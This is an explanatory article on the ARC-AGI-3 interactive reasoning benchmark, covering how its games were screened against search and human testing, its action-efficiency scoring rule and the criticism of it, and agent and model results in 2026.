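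The chance of a random win is a poor guide to how long an intelligent-looking search will take. The number of useful actions matters more if the search filters actions, and the number of distinct states matters more if it maps states.

ARC Prize's published accounts of how it built the benchmark don't mention testing the new games against a filtered or mapping search. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the methods of both prize-winning programs from the preview, but sets its acceptance limit only for a random player. The outside teams it names, at Duke University and Symbolica AI, worked on harnesses for language models. ARC Prize may have run such tests without publishing them. They would have been easy, since StochasticGoose's code is public and a completed state graph already shows how many states and actions a mapping program would have to cover.

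ARC Prize seems to have taken filtered search into account in other ways too. For example, Smit noted that the step bar now moves even after a useless action. The choice of games also changed. Five of the six preview games are among the full benchmark's 25 public games, most with fewer levels than before. The missing one is as66, on which random play had done best. It may have failed the new checks, though ARC Prize could have dropped it for an unrelated reason.

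### The human test

An impossible game could pass every check against random play, so ARC Prize also had to show that people could solve each game. It invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They received no instructions for individual games. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped the attempt after 30.

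About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them, playing independently, completed every level. Developers reworked games that failed, using recordings to see where players got stuck. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished r11l, six of 13 finished ls20, and two of 14 finished bp35. The 25 public games total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished.

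ARC Prize calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans" based on this test. The online commenter momom2 says comparing this figure with AI scores below 1% is "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing a measure to produce the desired result. Requiring two solvers is a low bar. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers solved it. If only one in twenty could, the chance would be 9%.

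The objection applies to claims about typical people. For screening games, two independent solvers are good evidence that a player can work out the rules from the screen alone, because a player is unlikely to get through six or more levels by luck in 20 minutes. The 42% completion rate shows that an ordinary player often doesn't manage it, at least in one short attempt.

The human test also limits how designers can defend against search. Testers must be able to find and carry out each solution in a few minutes, so designers cannot protect a level by requiring hundreds of exact moves. They have to rely on the number of plausible choices at each step, which a good filter reduces.

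### Public and hidden games

ARC Prize divided the 135 games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone can play them, as a demonstration of the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize tests commercial models on them over the internet |
| Private | 55 | Contest entries play them on closed servers |

Testing a model over the internet carries a small risk that the games will leak, so the contest has its own set. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one.

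*Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that writes code to model unfamiliar games, counts 183 levels in the public set, or about seven per game. At that rate, the whole benchmark would have just under 1,000 levels. ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), refers to "hundreds" of games and "thousands" of levels, which fits the number of candidates better than the three final sets.

The designers deliberately made the public games easier and chose them to be clear and fun. The hidden games are much harder for both people and programs, and their mechanics overlap little with the public ones. The 42% completion rate therefore probably overstates how often people would finish a hidden game. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, a prize-winner in the 2026 contest, told ARC Prize that tests on the public games did not reliably predict a program's place on the leaderboard.

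ARC-AGI-3's public games are deterministic, so anyone can solve them once, by search or by hand, and replay the moves. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human play. The benchmark has no equivalent of Atari's sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action, so it relies on keeping the scored games secret from developers to guard against stored solutions.

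Hand-tuned filters can also work poorly on hidden games. For example, the graph explorer's rules for spotting buttons and status bars may not suit a game with a different layout. A filter that learns during play, like StochasticGoose's, is less affected by an unfamiliar game, as long as it has enough actions to learn from.

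## Scoring by the number of actions used

A filtered or mapping search can still finish levels that pass the screening, so ARC Prize also relies on a scoring rule that gives almost no credit for a win that took far too many actions. The rule, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares the number of actions an agent used on each level with the number a person needed when seeing it for the first time. The agent's count includes the actions it takes to explore how the game works as well as those it takes to carry out a plan.

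*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an efficiency test could measure. It counts only actions, partly because they allow people and programs to be compared directly.

### The formula

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule. For each level *l* that the agent completes, the level score is

*S*<sub>*l*</sub> = min(1.15, (*h*<sub>*l*</sub> / *a*<sub>*l*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

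where *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the human baseline for that level and *a*<sub>*l*</sub> is the number of actions the agent took. An unfinished level scores 0. Matching the baseline earns 100%, taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. If the agent completes the first *k* of *n* levels, the game score is

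*E* = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*<sub>1</sub> + 2·*S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*·*S*<sub>*n*</sub>) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

The first term sets the maximum score for a game. An agent that completes four of five levels cannot score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used. The final score is the unweighted average over all games.

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* instead applies the cap before squaring, as min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, which would allow a level score of 132%. The accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%, as does the current documentation. *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) both describe the official scoring software as applying the cap after squaring, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. The difference affects only agents that use fewer actions than the human baseline. An agent reaches the cap with about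 7% fewer actions than the baseline under the current rule, but would need 13% fewer under the printed formula.

RHAE is modelled on success weighted by path length (SPL), a robot navigation measure that Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. A robot scores 0 if it fails to reach its destination. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, so a robot that travels 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 50%. RHAE replaces the shortest route with a person's first attempt, squares the ratio, and weights the levels. It also needs a cap, which SPL does not, because an agent can use fewer actions than the person did.

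ARC Prize has revised the rule several times. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the square and the level weights to 9 March 2026 and two further changes to 14 April, when the baseline moved from the second-best player to the median player and the cap on a level rose from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who missed the baseline on one level finished below 100%, even after beating it easily on every other level. ARC Prize says the April changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. Scores from before and after that date are still hard to compare, because ARC Prize replaced fifteen of the public games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* calculates that the human baselines for those games rose by 11% in total.

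### The human baseline

The baseline for a level is the upper median of the action counts of first-time players who completed it. With five such players, the baseline is the third-lowest count. With four, it is also the third-lowest, because the upper median is the higher of the two middle counts.

On vc33, nine of the ten testers completed the first level, so its baseline is the fifth-lowest action count. Six completed the seventh and last level, so its baseline is the fourth-lowest. The two baselines can come from different people, and testers who got stuck do not affect the baselines for later levels. Only two of 14 testers finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their two counts.

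ARC Prize compares actions level by level because levels differ greatly in length. The first level of vc33 takes a person fewer than five actions, and the sixth takes about fifty. If all actions were counted in a single total, five wasted actions on the sixth level would cancel out perfect play on the first.

Some testers restarted a level after finding the solution so they could finish it in fewer moves. If the moves before a restart did not count for them, the baseline leaves out exploration that counts toward an agent's total.

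### One game scored twice

Suppose a game has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. One agent, the planner, uses close to the human number of actions. Another, the searcher, needs 100 times the human number on every level.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Planner's actions | Planner's level score | Searcher's actions | Searcher's level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
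| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped from 156%) | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 56.25% | 3,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4,000 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5,000 | 0.01% |

The planner's score for the game is

The average of the five scores, weighted from 1 to 5, is (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5625 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 1) / 15 = 12.40 / 15 = 82.7%.

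The searcher won every level but scored only 0.01%. If the planner had not finished the last level, it would still have scored 49.3%. An agent that finished only the first level, at a human pace, would score 1/15, or 6.7%, more than 600 times the searcher's score.

Real searches can do much worse than the searcher in this example. The graph explorer took a median of about 69,000 steps on the sixth level of vc33, in the runs that solved it. With a human count of 50, its score for the level would be

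(50 / 69,000)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.0000005, or about 0.00005%.

This is only an illustration, because the graph explorer played the preview version of vc33, which had nine levels instead of seven, and ARC Prize never scored it under the current rule. On the first level, the graph explorer typically took nine actions. If a person needs four, that level would earn about 20%. The first level would contribute about 60,000 times as much to the game score as the sixth, even though the sixth is weighted six times as heavily.

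### The cut-off at five times the human count

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's own tests of commercial models also stop the agent on a level after it has used five times the human baseline number of actions. The stated reason is cost, since testing a leading model on the whole benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

A search that needs long exploration would rarely get past this limit. On the sixth level of vc33, the graph explorer would have to stop after about 250 actions, less than 0.5% of the number it used. StochasticGoose would probably not get past the first level, where it wasted nearly 350 clicks in the preview, because the limit there is below 25 actions. If a dozen of the 4,096 cells respond, 24 random clicks have about a 7% chance of hitting one.

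The cut-off has a negligible effect on scores, as *ARC-AGI-3* claims, only for agents that would stay slow on later levels. An agent loses little on the level where it is stopped, because finishing that level with more than five times the human count would have earned less than 4%, but it also loses the chance to play later levels. Suppose an agent takes six times the human count on the first of five levels while it works out the rules, then plays the other four at a human pace. Without the cut-off it would score 93.5%. With the cut-off it scores 0, assuming that stopping the agent ends the game.

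ARC Prize's current testing policy sets a spending limit but does not mention a limit on actions, so it is unclear whether the cut-off still applies.

### The dispute over the formula

Critics objected to the scoring rule as soon as the full benchmark came out, and Chollet defended it in an online discussion. Chollet wrote that the rule is meant to discount brute-force attempts and to reward agents for solving harder levels instead of tutorials. Chollet also called it a fairly standard measure because it comes from robot navigation. The basic ratio is fairly standard, but critics mainly dispute the squaring and the level weights, which are not part of SPL, the navigation measure.

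The online commenter momom2 sees no reason to penalise slower play quadratically. The penalty is steep even close to human level. An agent that uses 10% more actions than the baseline scores 83%, and one that uses 50% more scores 44%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a plain ratio would give half credit for taking twice as many actions as a person, which would make it hard to tell an agent near human level from a clearly worse one.

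Brute-force search would score poorly even without squaring. An agent that takes 100 times as many actions as people would score only 1% with a plain ratio. Squaring matters most for agents that take between one and ten times as many actions as people, and few of those are brute-force searches. It can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose one agent matches the human count on one game and takes five times as many actions on another, while a second agent takes 1.5 times the human count on both. Plain ratios would put the second agent ahead, by 67% to 60%, but squared ratios would put the first ahead, by 52% to 44%.

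StochasticGoose scored 12.58% in the preview, before ARC Prize began squaring each level's efficiency. If the program was equally efficient on each of its 18 levels, squaring would have reduced that score to about 2%. If its efficiency varied between levels, the reduced score would have been somewhat higher.

Critics also objected that the human baseline was far from an average person's performance. At launch, it was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Chollet replied that the testers were ordinary members of the public, many of them out of work or underemployed, and that the second-best result still fell well short of the best possible first attempt. He thought most people in the discussion would beat it. ARC Prize nevertheless switched to the median in April, partly because luck could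 decide the second-best result. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach.

The median is still a stricter standard than an average person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. The difference can be estimated from ARC Prize's published results. For five of the public games, they list how far each of ten testers got. Applying the game ceiling to each tester gives the highest score that person could have received, however efficiently they played.

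| Game | Testers who finished | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

The average over the five games is 67%, but the true figure must be lower because many testers used more actions than the baseline on levels they completed. This fits momom2's rough estimate, made from ARC Prize's charts with the help of an AI model, that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. A score of 100% requires finishing every level in about as many actions as a typical successful player, which is better than the average person would do.

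The choice of baseline makes little difference to brute-force scores. Doubling every baseline would at most quadruple an agent's score, which would raise the searcher's score in the worked example from 0.01% to 0.04%.

Another complaint concerns the level weights. In a game with seven levels, the first counts for 1/28 of the score and the first three together for 21%. ARC Prize justifies the low weights by describing these levels as easy tutorials. But as a result, the score gives little information about agents that learn the basics of many games but cannot combine them later. *Witness* (2026) describes a puzzle benchmark that also uses RHAE, but its main score covers only the first five of each game's twenty levels, and a second score covers all twenty. The benchmark also reports uncapped scores and compares agents with the best possible solution as well as with people.

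That last comparison helps with a problem momom2 raises, which is that the human baseline is close to the best possible solution on some levels and far from it on others. Equally skilled play can therefore earn different scores on different levels.

A low score can also hide how much an agent completed. An agent that finishes every level of every game with ten times the human number of actions scores 1%. An agent that finishes the first level at a human pace in about one in five six-level games, and finishes nothing else, also scores 1%. ARC Prize argues, correctly, that counting only completed levels would hide how efficiently an agent learned. Publishing both the score and the number of completed levels, as ARC Prize did for the preview contest, solves the problem. The cut-off at five times the human count also limits the ambiguity. When it applies, an agent that finishes every level scores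 at least 4%, so a lower score means that the agent left levels unfinished.

The 115% cap hides differences between agents that use fewer actions than people. An agent that uses half as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets the same score as one that uses 7% fewer. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average, in tests where the model's reasoning was carried over between turns. Banwait's agent, a language model that writes its own search routines, completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. It matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of them and reached the cap on 62%, so only about 4% fell between the two. These results partly support momom2's description of RHAE as close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches people.

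### Search that costs no actions

RHAE counts only the actions an agent takes in the game. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a reset counts as an action, so a search that restarts a level hundreds of times adds hundreds of actions to its count. The official definition is less clear about useless clicks, since it refers to inputs that affect the state of the game. But a click that uses up one of the player's limited steps does change the state, even when nothing else happens.

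RHAE does not count moves that an agent simulates in its own model of the game. *Schema* gives an example from the third level of ls20. The agent wrote a program that described the rules, and its software then searched for a route to the goal by simulating moves in that program. The search expanded 2,496 simulated states and found a 15-step plan. RHAE counts those 15 actions and any the agent took earlier on the level to learn the rules. If a person also needed 15 actions, the plan alone would score 100%, while taking one action in the game for each expansion would score about 0.004%.

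This kind of search can therefore raise a score considerably. On the fifth level of ls20, the agent in *Schema* took 65 actions with its planning tools and 233 without them, although its program had correctly predicted every move recorded by the start of the level. Unless the cap applies, that difference multiplies the level score by almost 13. The search may be mechanical, but it works only if the agent has first described the rules well enough to simulate them, which a program that merely clicks until something happens does not do.

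People can also plan without using actions, so leaving thought out of the count does not favour machines in principle. However, a person cannot try thousands of moves in an exact copy of the game. ARC Prize similarly notes that human testers had no such tools in tests where GPT-6 Astra could run code, so those results reflect the model and its tools together.

ARC Prize accounts for computation by publishing its cost. Its *Leaderboard* plots the cost per task against the score, using the models' retail prices. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games at a cost of $18,817, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but every published GPT-6 Astra run cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000.

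An agent's cost is a poor measure of how much it searched. Most of the money goes to running the language model, while ordinary code can simulate a few thousand moves of a simple game in seconds for almost nothing. Searching inside an accurate simulation of the game therefore adds little to the action count or the cost. By default, ARC Prize does not let models run code in its official tests, so they have to do any such search in their own reasoning, which does add to the cost.

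## What happened on the full benchmark in 2026

Simple search had little success once ARC Prize counted every action. The best evidence comes from the 2026 contest, in which each program played hidden games for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. StochasticGoose is small enough to run easily within those limits, but the three entries that won the contest's first milestone prize at the end of June all relied on language models.

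ARC Prize awarded $37,500 to the best open-source entries submitted by 30 June. The Duck, from Tufa Labs, came first, Reki came second, and forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, came third. Banwait gives scores on the hidden games of 1.21% for The Duck and 0.87% for Reki. An open-source search program can therefore have scored at most 0.87%, or it would have placed in the top two. This limit doesn't cover programs whose code was kept private. It is consistent with the earlier estimate that squaring would have cut StochasticGoose's preview score to about 2%, because the preview included as66, the game most open to random play. Tufa Labs, which had built StochasticGoose, entered a language-model agent instead.

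The June scores are too low to show how many levels each program finished. An agent that finishes only the first of a game's seven levels, at a human pace, earns 3.6% for that game. An agent that did this in one of every three such games, and finished no levels in the others, would match the Duck's average. A search that finished every level of every game but took nine times as many actions as a person would have scored 1.23% and won first prize. Probably no search did this, because the graph explorer needed about 1,400 times as many actions as a person on the sixth level of vc33. Still, the June results are evidence about efficiency, and a search may have finished more levels than the winners did.

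### The June winners

The Duck runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open language model, which plays by writing and running Python code. The code can read the game state, take an action and examine the result. The model can view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that enlarges one region. When the conversation gets too long, the program drops the oldest messages so the game can continue until time runs out. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had lowered the score, and that the gains came from better models and from showing them pictures as well as text.

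Reki and forge are simpler. Each shows recent frames as pictures to Gemma-4-31B, another open model, and asks for the next move in a fixed format. Reki's model describes what changed, makes a short plan and names the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, it updates its notes on the game. forge can generate several moves and choose among them in a separate step, but its best run had all such additions turned off.

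Reki also contains a click filter much like those of the search programs. Fixed rules favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours for fallback and exploratory clicks. Another rule stops clicks on a type of object for the rest of the level if clicking it has never changed anything. This saves actions, but it removes candidates instead of postponing them, so it could rule out an object like the grey panel in the invented level before the panel becomes useful.

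### How Schema writes down the rules

More successful agents keep a game model, their own description of how the game works, and test plans in it without acting in the game. One example is Schema, a harness by researchers at Impossible Research, UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. In Schema, the language model writes a program that predicts the next frame, including whether the level will end, from the current frame and an action. The language model can work in any order but generally follows four steps.

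1. Write or revise the program so that it explains what the game has done so far.
2. Replay all the recorded moves through the program and list those it predicts wrongly.
3. Search inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a target.
4. Carry out the plan one action at a time and compare each new frame with the prediction. At the first mismatch, drop the rest of the plan.

The target in step 3 can be the end of the level or a situation where the agent can test a rule it is unsure about.

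*Schema* gives an example from the third level of ls20, where the agent's program did not yet include colour changes. The program predicted that the symbol the player carries would stay orange after a certain move, but it turned blue. The harness cancelled the rest of the plan. In a replay, the program correctly predicted the results of all 139 recorded moves except this one. The agent added a rule for the marker that changes colours, and the revised program predicted all 139 correctly. A breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, then found the 15-step plan described earlier after reaching only 795 distinct simulated situations.

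The graph explorer never solved the preview version of this level, although its search was not much cruder than Schema's. Its state graph stores results one situation at a time, so after finding the colour change with one shape, the explorer must find it again with every other shape. Schema's agent needed to see the change only once, because its rule covers every situation in which the player touches the marker. The comparison is loose, since ls20 had eight levels in the preview and has seven now.

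An agent can also reuse a written rule much later. MazeBench, a separate benchmark, is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms. In one room, Schema's agent learned that the player slides on ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it reached a new ice maze and added the room's layout to its program without changing the movement rules. Searching with the program, it found a 38-action route to the prize, and every frame along the way matched the program's prediction.

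### Schema's results on the public games

Schema's scores cover only the 25 public games. Its researchers compared it with Claude Code and Codex, general programming harnesses in which the same models can run code and keep notes.

| Model | Programming harness | Schema | Games finished with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
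| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |

With Claude Fable 5, Schema finished all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. It used fewer actions than the baseline on 163 levels. The same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on these games in ARC Prize's basic harness, which has no such tools.

The training data of all three models ends in January or February 2026, before the full benchmark came out in March, so the models are unlikely to have memorised most of its public games. They could have memorised ls20, vc33 and ft09, because preview versions of those games had been public since July 2025. The harness developers could also study the public games while building it.

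Zeng, Wang and colleagues first announced these results in July, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reporting 98.98% with a more generous method. They ran Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the higher score. An agent in a contest on hidden games could not do this, because it would need to know its scores to choose which games to repeat. The 99.2% in the later paper comes from Fable 5 alone.

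The researchers changed one part of the harness at a time to find out which parts mattered, testing Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version | Score on ten games | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% | – |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% | 10.6 points |
| No planning tools | 59.2% | 13.7 points |
| Rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% | 14.1 points |
| No comparison with predictions during play | 52.4% | 20.5 points |

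Chance probably affects these scores a good deal. In the main results, the full version averaged 84.8% on the same ten games with the same model, 12 points more than in this test. The test's limit of 2,000 actions per game does not obviously explain the gap, since the main run completed its last level in every game within 956 actions. Differences of a few points between the reduced versions therefore mean little. However, all four changes lowered the score, and the drops would be larger if measured against the main run.

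The largest loss came from removing the step that compares predictions with what happens during play. In the second level of ls20, a version without this step assumed that the player could use refuelling stations more than once, and began a 43-action plan that depended on this. The station vanished when the player left it on the first action, but the agent carried out the other 42 and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after an unnoticed mismatch within the same plan.

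### Other agents that write game models

Several groups built similar agents in 2026. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early one from May. The agent could write useful game models but was unreliable at exploring, comparing alternative models and using the models it had. The paper calls hidden games the decisive test, because tools developed on the public games may be unintentionally tailored to them.

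*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that treats each batch of actions as an experiment and must submit a prediction with it. This single agent, with 50 lines of instructions, replaced an earlier system of six specialised agents. It scored 85.1% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.3% for the same model in ARC Prize's harness. It scored 50.2% with the older GPT-5.5.

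Announcements of such results sometimes mix scores from public and hidden games. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another of its systems, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% comes from the public games, but the 30% baseline matches the 30.2% that Opus 5 scored on the hidden, semi-private games. The hidden games are harder, so some of the 70-point gain probably comes from the change of games.

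The contest gives a more extreme example of how poorly a public score can predict performance on hidden games. Prime Agent, an open harness, scored 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Banwait modified it for the contest, where it had to use a much smaller model, and it scored between 0.00% and 0.27% on the hidden games. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without finishing one. The model and time limit changed along with the games, so the drop does not measure how far Prime Agent had adapted to the public set.

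### The end of the contest

Banwait's own agent, Sarbloh, later scored 16.53% on the hidden games. Banwait credits its perception software, which finds the objects in a frame, measures how they relate to each other and gives the model a short briefing. This seems to contradict Tufa Labs' report that hand-made tools did harm, but there is only modest evidence that the briefing improves play. In two runs on the public games, Sarbloh scored 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. Sarbloh also used a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, than The Duck did, so the briefing can't be the only reason its hidden score was nearly 14 times The Duck's.

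ARC Prize released the final results on 4 December. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, about 60 times The Duck's June score, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. Like the June winners, the final winners published their code and ran their systems offline. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. That leaderboard shows scores while a contest is running, but the organisers use a separate one for the final ranking, so the score doesn't mean that the system was better than the winner.

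Frieder's agent tests ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so that it keeps its findings when older text no longer fits in the language model's context window. The system doesn't train on the games it plays, and it has no learned method for choosing exploratory actions, unlike StochasticGoose, whose main component was such a method.

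Much of the remaining work went into speed. A nine-hour limit on one graphics card restricts how much reasoning a language model can do, so Frieder removed parts of a model with 176 billion parameters and stored most of the rest at three bits per number. A small helper model predicts the next words for the large model to check, which speeds up the large model's output. One submission also switched after six hours to a version of the model further trained with reinforcement learning.

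Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. The comparison with Sarbloh supports this. Both systems started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and had the same type of graphics card and nine hours, yet one scored 75.56% and the other 16.53%. Both let the model write code and test its ideas, so that approach alone does not guarantee a high score.

### Commercial models on the hidden games

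ARC Prize tests commercial models on the 55 semi-private games and does not limit them to nine hours or one graphics card. The table gives the best score for each model. The months show when each model was released, except in the December rows, where they show when ARC Prize published the results.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
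| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A better search would not have fixed the spring models' failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of play together with the models' reasoning. One of the three common failures was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game. StochasticGoose's network had learned even less, since it could predict only that something would change.

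Training data may account for part of the rise. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were trained on text collected up to May and April 2026, respectively, after the public games came out in March. That text could not have included the hidden games, but it may have described the format, the scoring and the kinds of rules to expect. Such knowledge is unlikely to explain most of GPT-6 Astra's result, because the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones.

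ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Schema's harness instructs a model to write a representation of the game and provides the tools to do so, whereas GPT-6 Astra made one in its own reasoning, in tests where it could not run code. In March, according to The Decoder, ARC Prize had expected the best ideas from harness research to become part of the models themselves, as step-by-step reasoning had.

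### The dispute over harnesses

When the full benchmark came out, ARC Prize reported official scores only for systems that nobody had specially prepared for it. *ARC-AGI-3* compares such a system to a person who walks into a testing centre without training, a briefing or tools. If a developer studies the games and writes a harness for them, the model's score partly reflects the developer's intelligence. Chollet argued that a true AGI would not need human help with a particular task if ordinary people can do it unaided. Scores from special harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own results.

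A test with Duke University supported this rule. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on one they didn't. The model could evidently read the frames and send commands, so a lack of those skills didn't cause the 0% score. The harness's strategies worked on the first game and failed on the second. Two games are too few to show how well a harness does on average, and the test didn't cover harnesses without strategies.

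OpenAI raised that second question in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects to how ARC Prize's harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see only about the last 40 frames, and some levels take people more actions than that.

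OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, one to keep the model's reasoning from one action to the next and one to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game, it went from finishing at most the first level to finishing all six. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games, which would put the model below that average even with the new settings.

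Neither setting contains any information about the games, so the Duke test result does not apply to them. OpenAI uses both in its own products, and human testers could also remember their earlier thoughts. But ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and a setting that works only with one company's software makes this harder.

By September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* was reporting both kinds of result. Under its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, but its 81.2% is lower than either of the December scores with an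 adapter.

Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is stronger than the scores support. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with an adapter that works in much the same way. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapter let GPT-6 Astra use abilities that were weaker in the older model.

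### How much of this is still search

Planning in a game model can involve a great deal of search. Schema offers several standard methods, and the breadth-first search it used on ls20 is as mechanical as any method in the preview contest. On the fifth level of a game called cn04, the player has to move and rotate pieces, one of which can grow, so that their connectors meet. Schema's agent wrote code that went through the possible positions and rotations until all 14 connectors formed pairs and no pieces overlapped. It finished the level in 279 actions, compared with 1,219 for a version that kept its rules in prose.

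This is not brute force in the sense used here, because the agent has a theory of why a plan should work. That theory has to include the winning condition, which StochasticGoose could do without because the real game signalled when a level was over. *ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning among the abilities it is meant to test, and a breadth-first search in a finished game model does only the planning.

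Finding the right program is also a search, and it resembles the first ARC contest more than the preview. Icecuber's solver could freely test candidate rules on the example grids, and Schema can freely test candidate programs on its recorded moves. They differ in the number of candidates. Icecuber's solver stored an average of about 2.2 million results for each puzzle it solved, while a language model usually revises one program in response to a specific error. A program that fits all the recorded moves can still be wrong about the next one, as happened with the refuelling stations in ls20. Similarly, some of icecuber's programs fitted every example but failed the test.

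The biggest change is in how agents use actions in the real game. Before Sarbloh's first move on ls20, its briefing contained two guesses, that a blue and orange square was the player and that a yellow bar showed how many moves remained, with a test for each. The model read the briefing and examined the board for six turns without acting, then pressed one key. The square moved and the bar shrank, which confirmed both guesses. StochasticGoose, by contrast, used nearly 350 clicks on vc33 just to find out what it could click.

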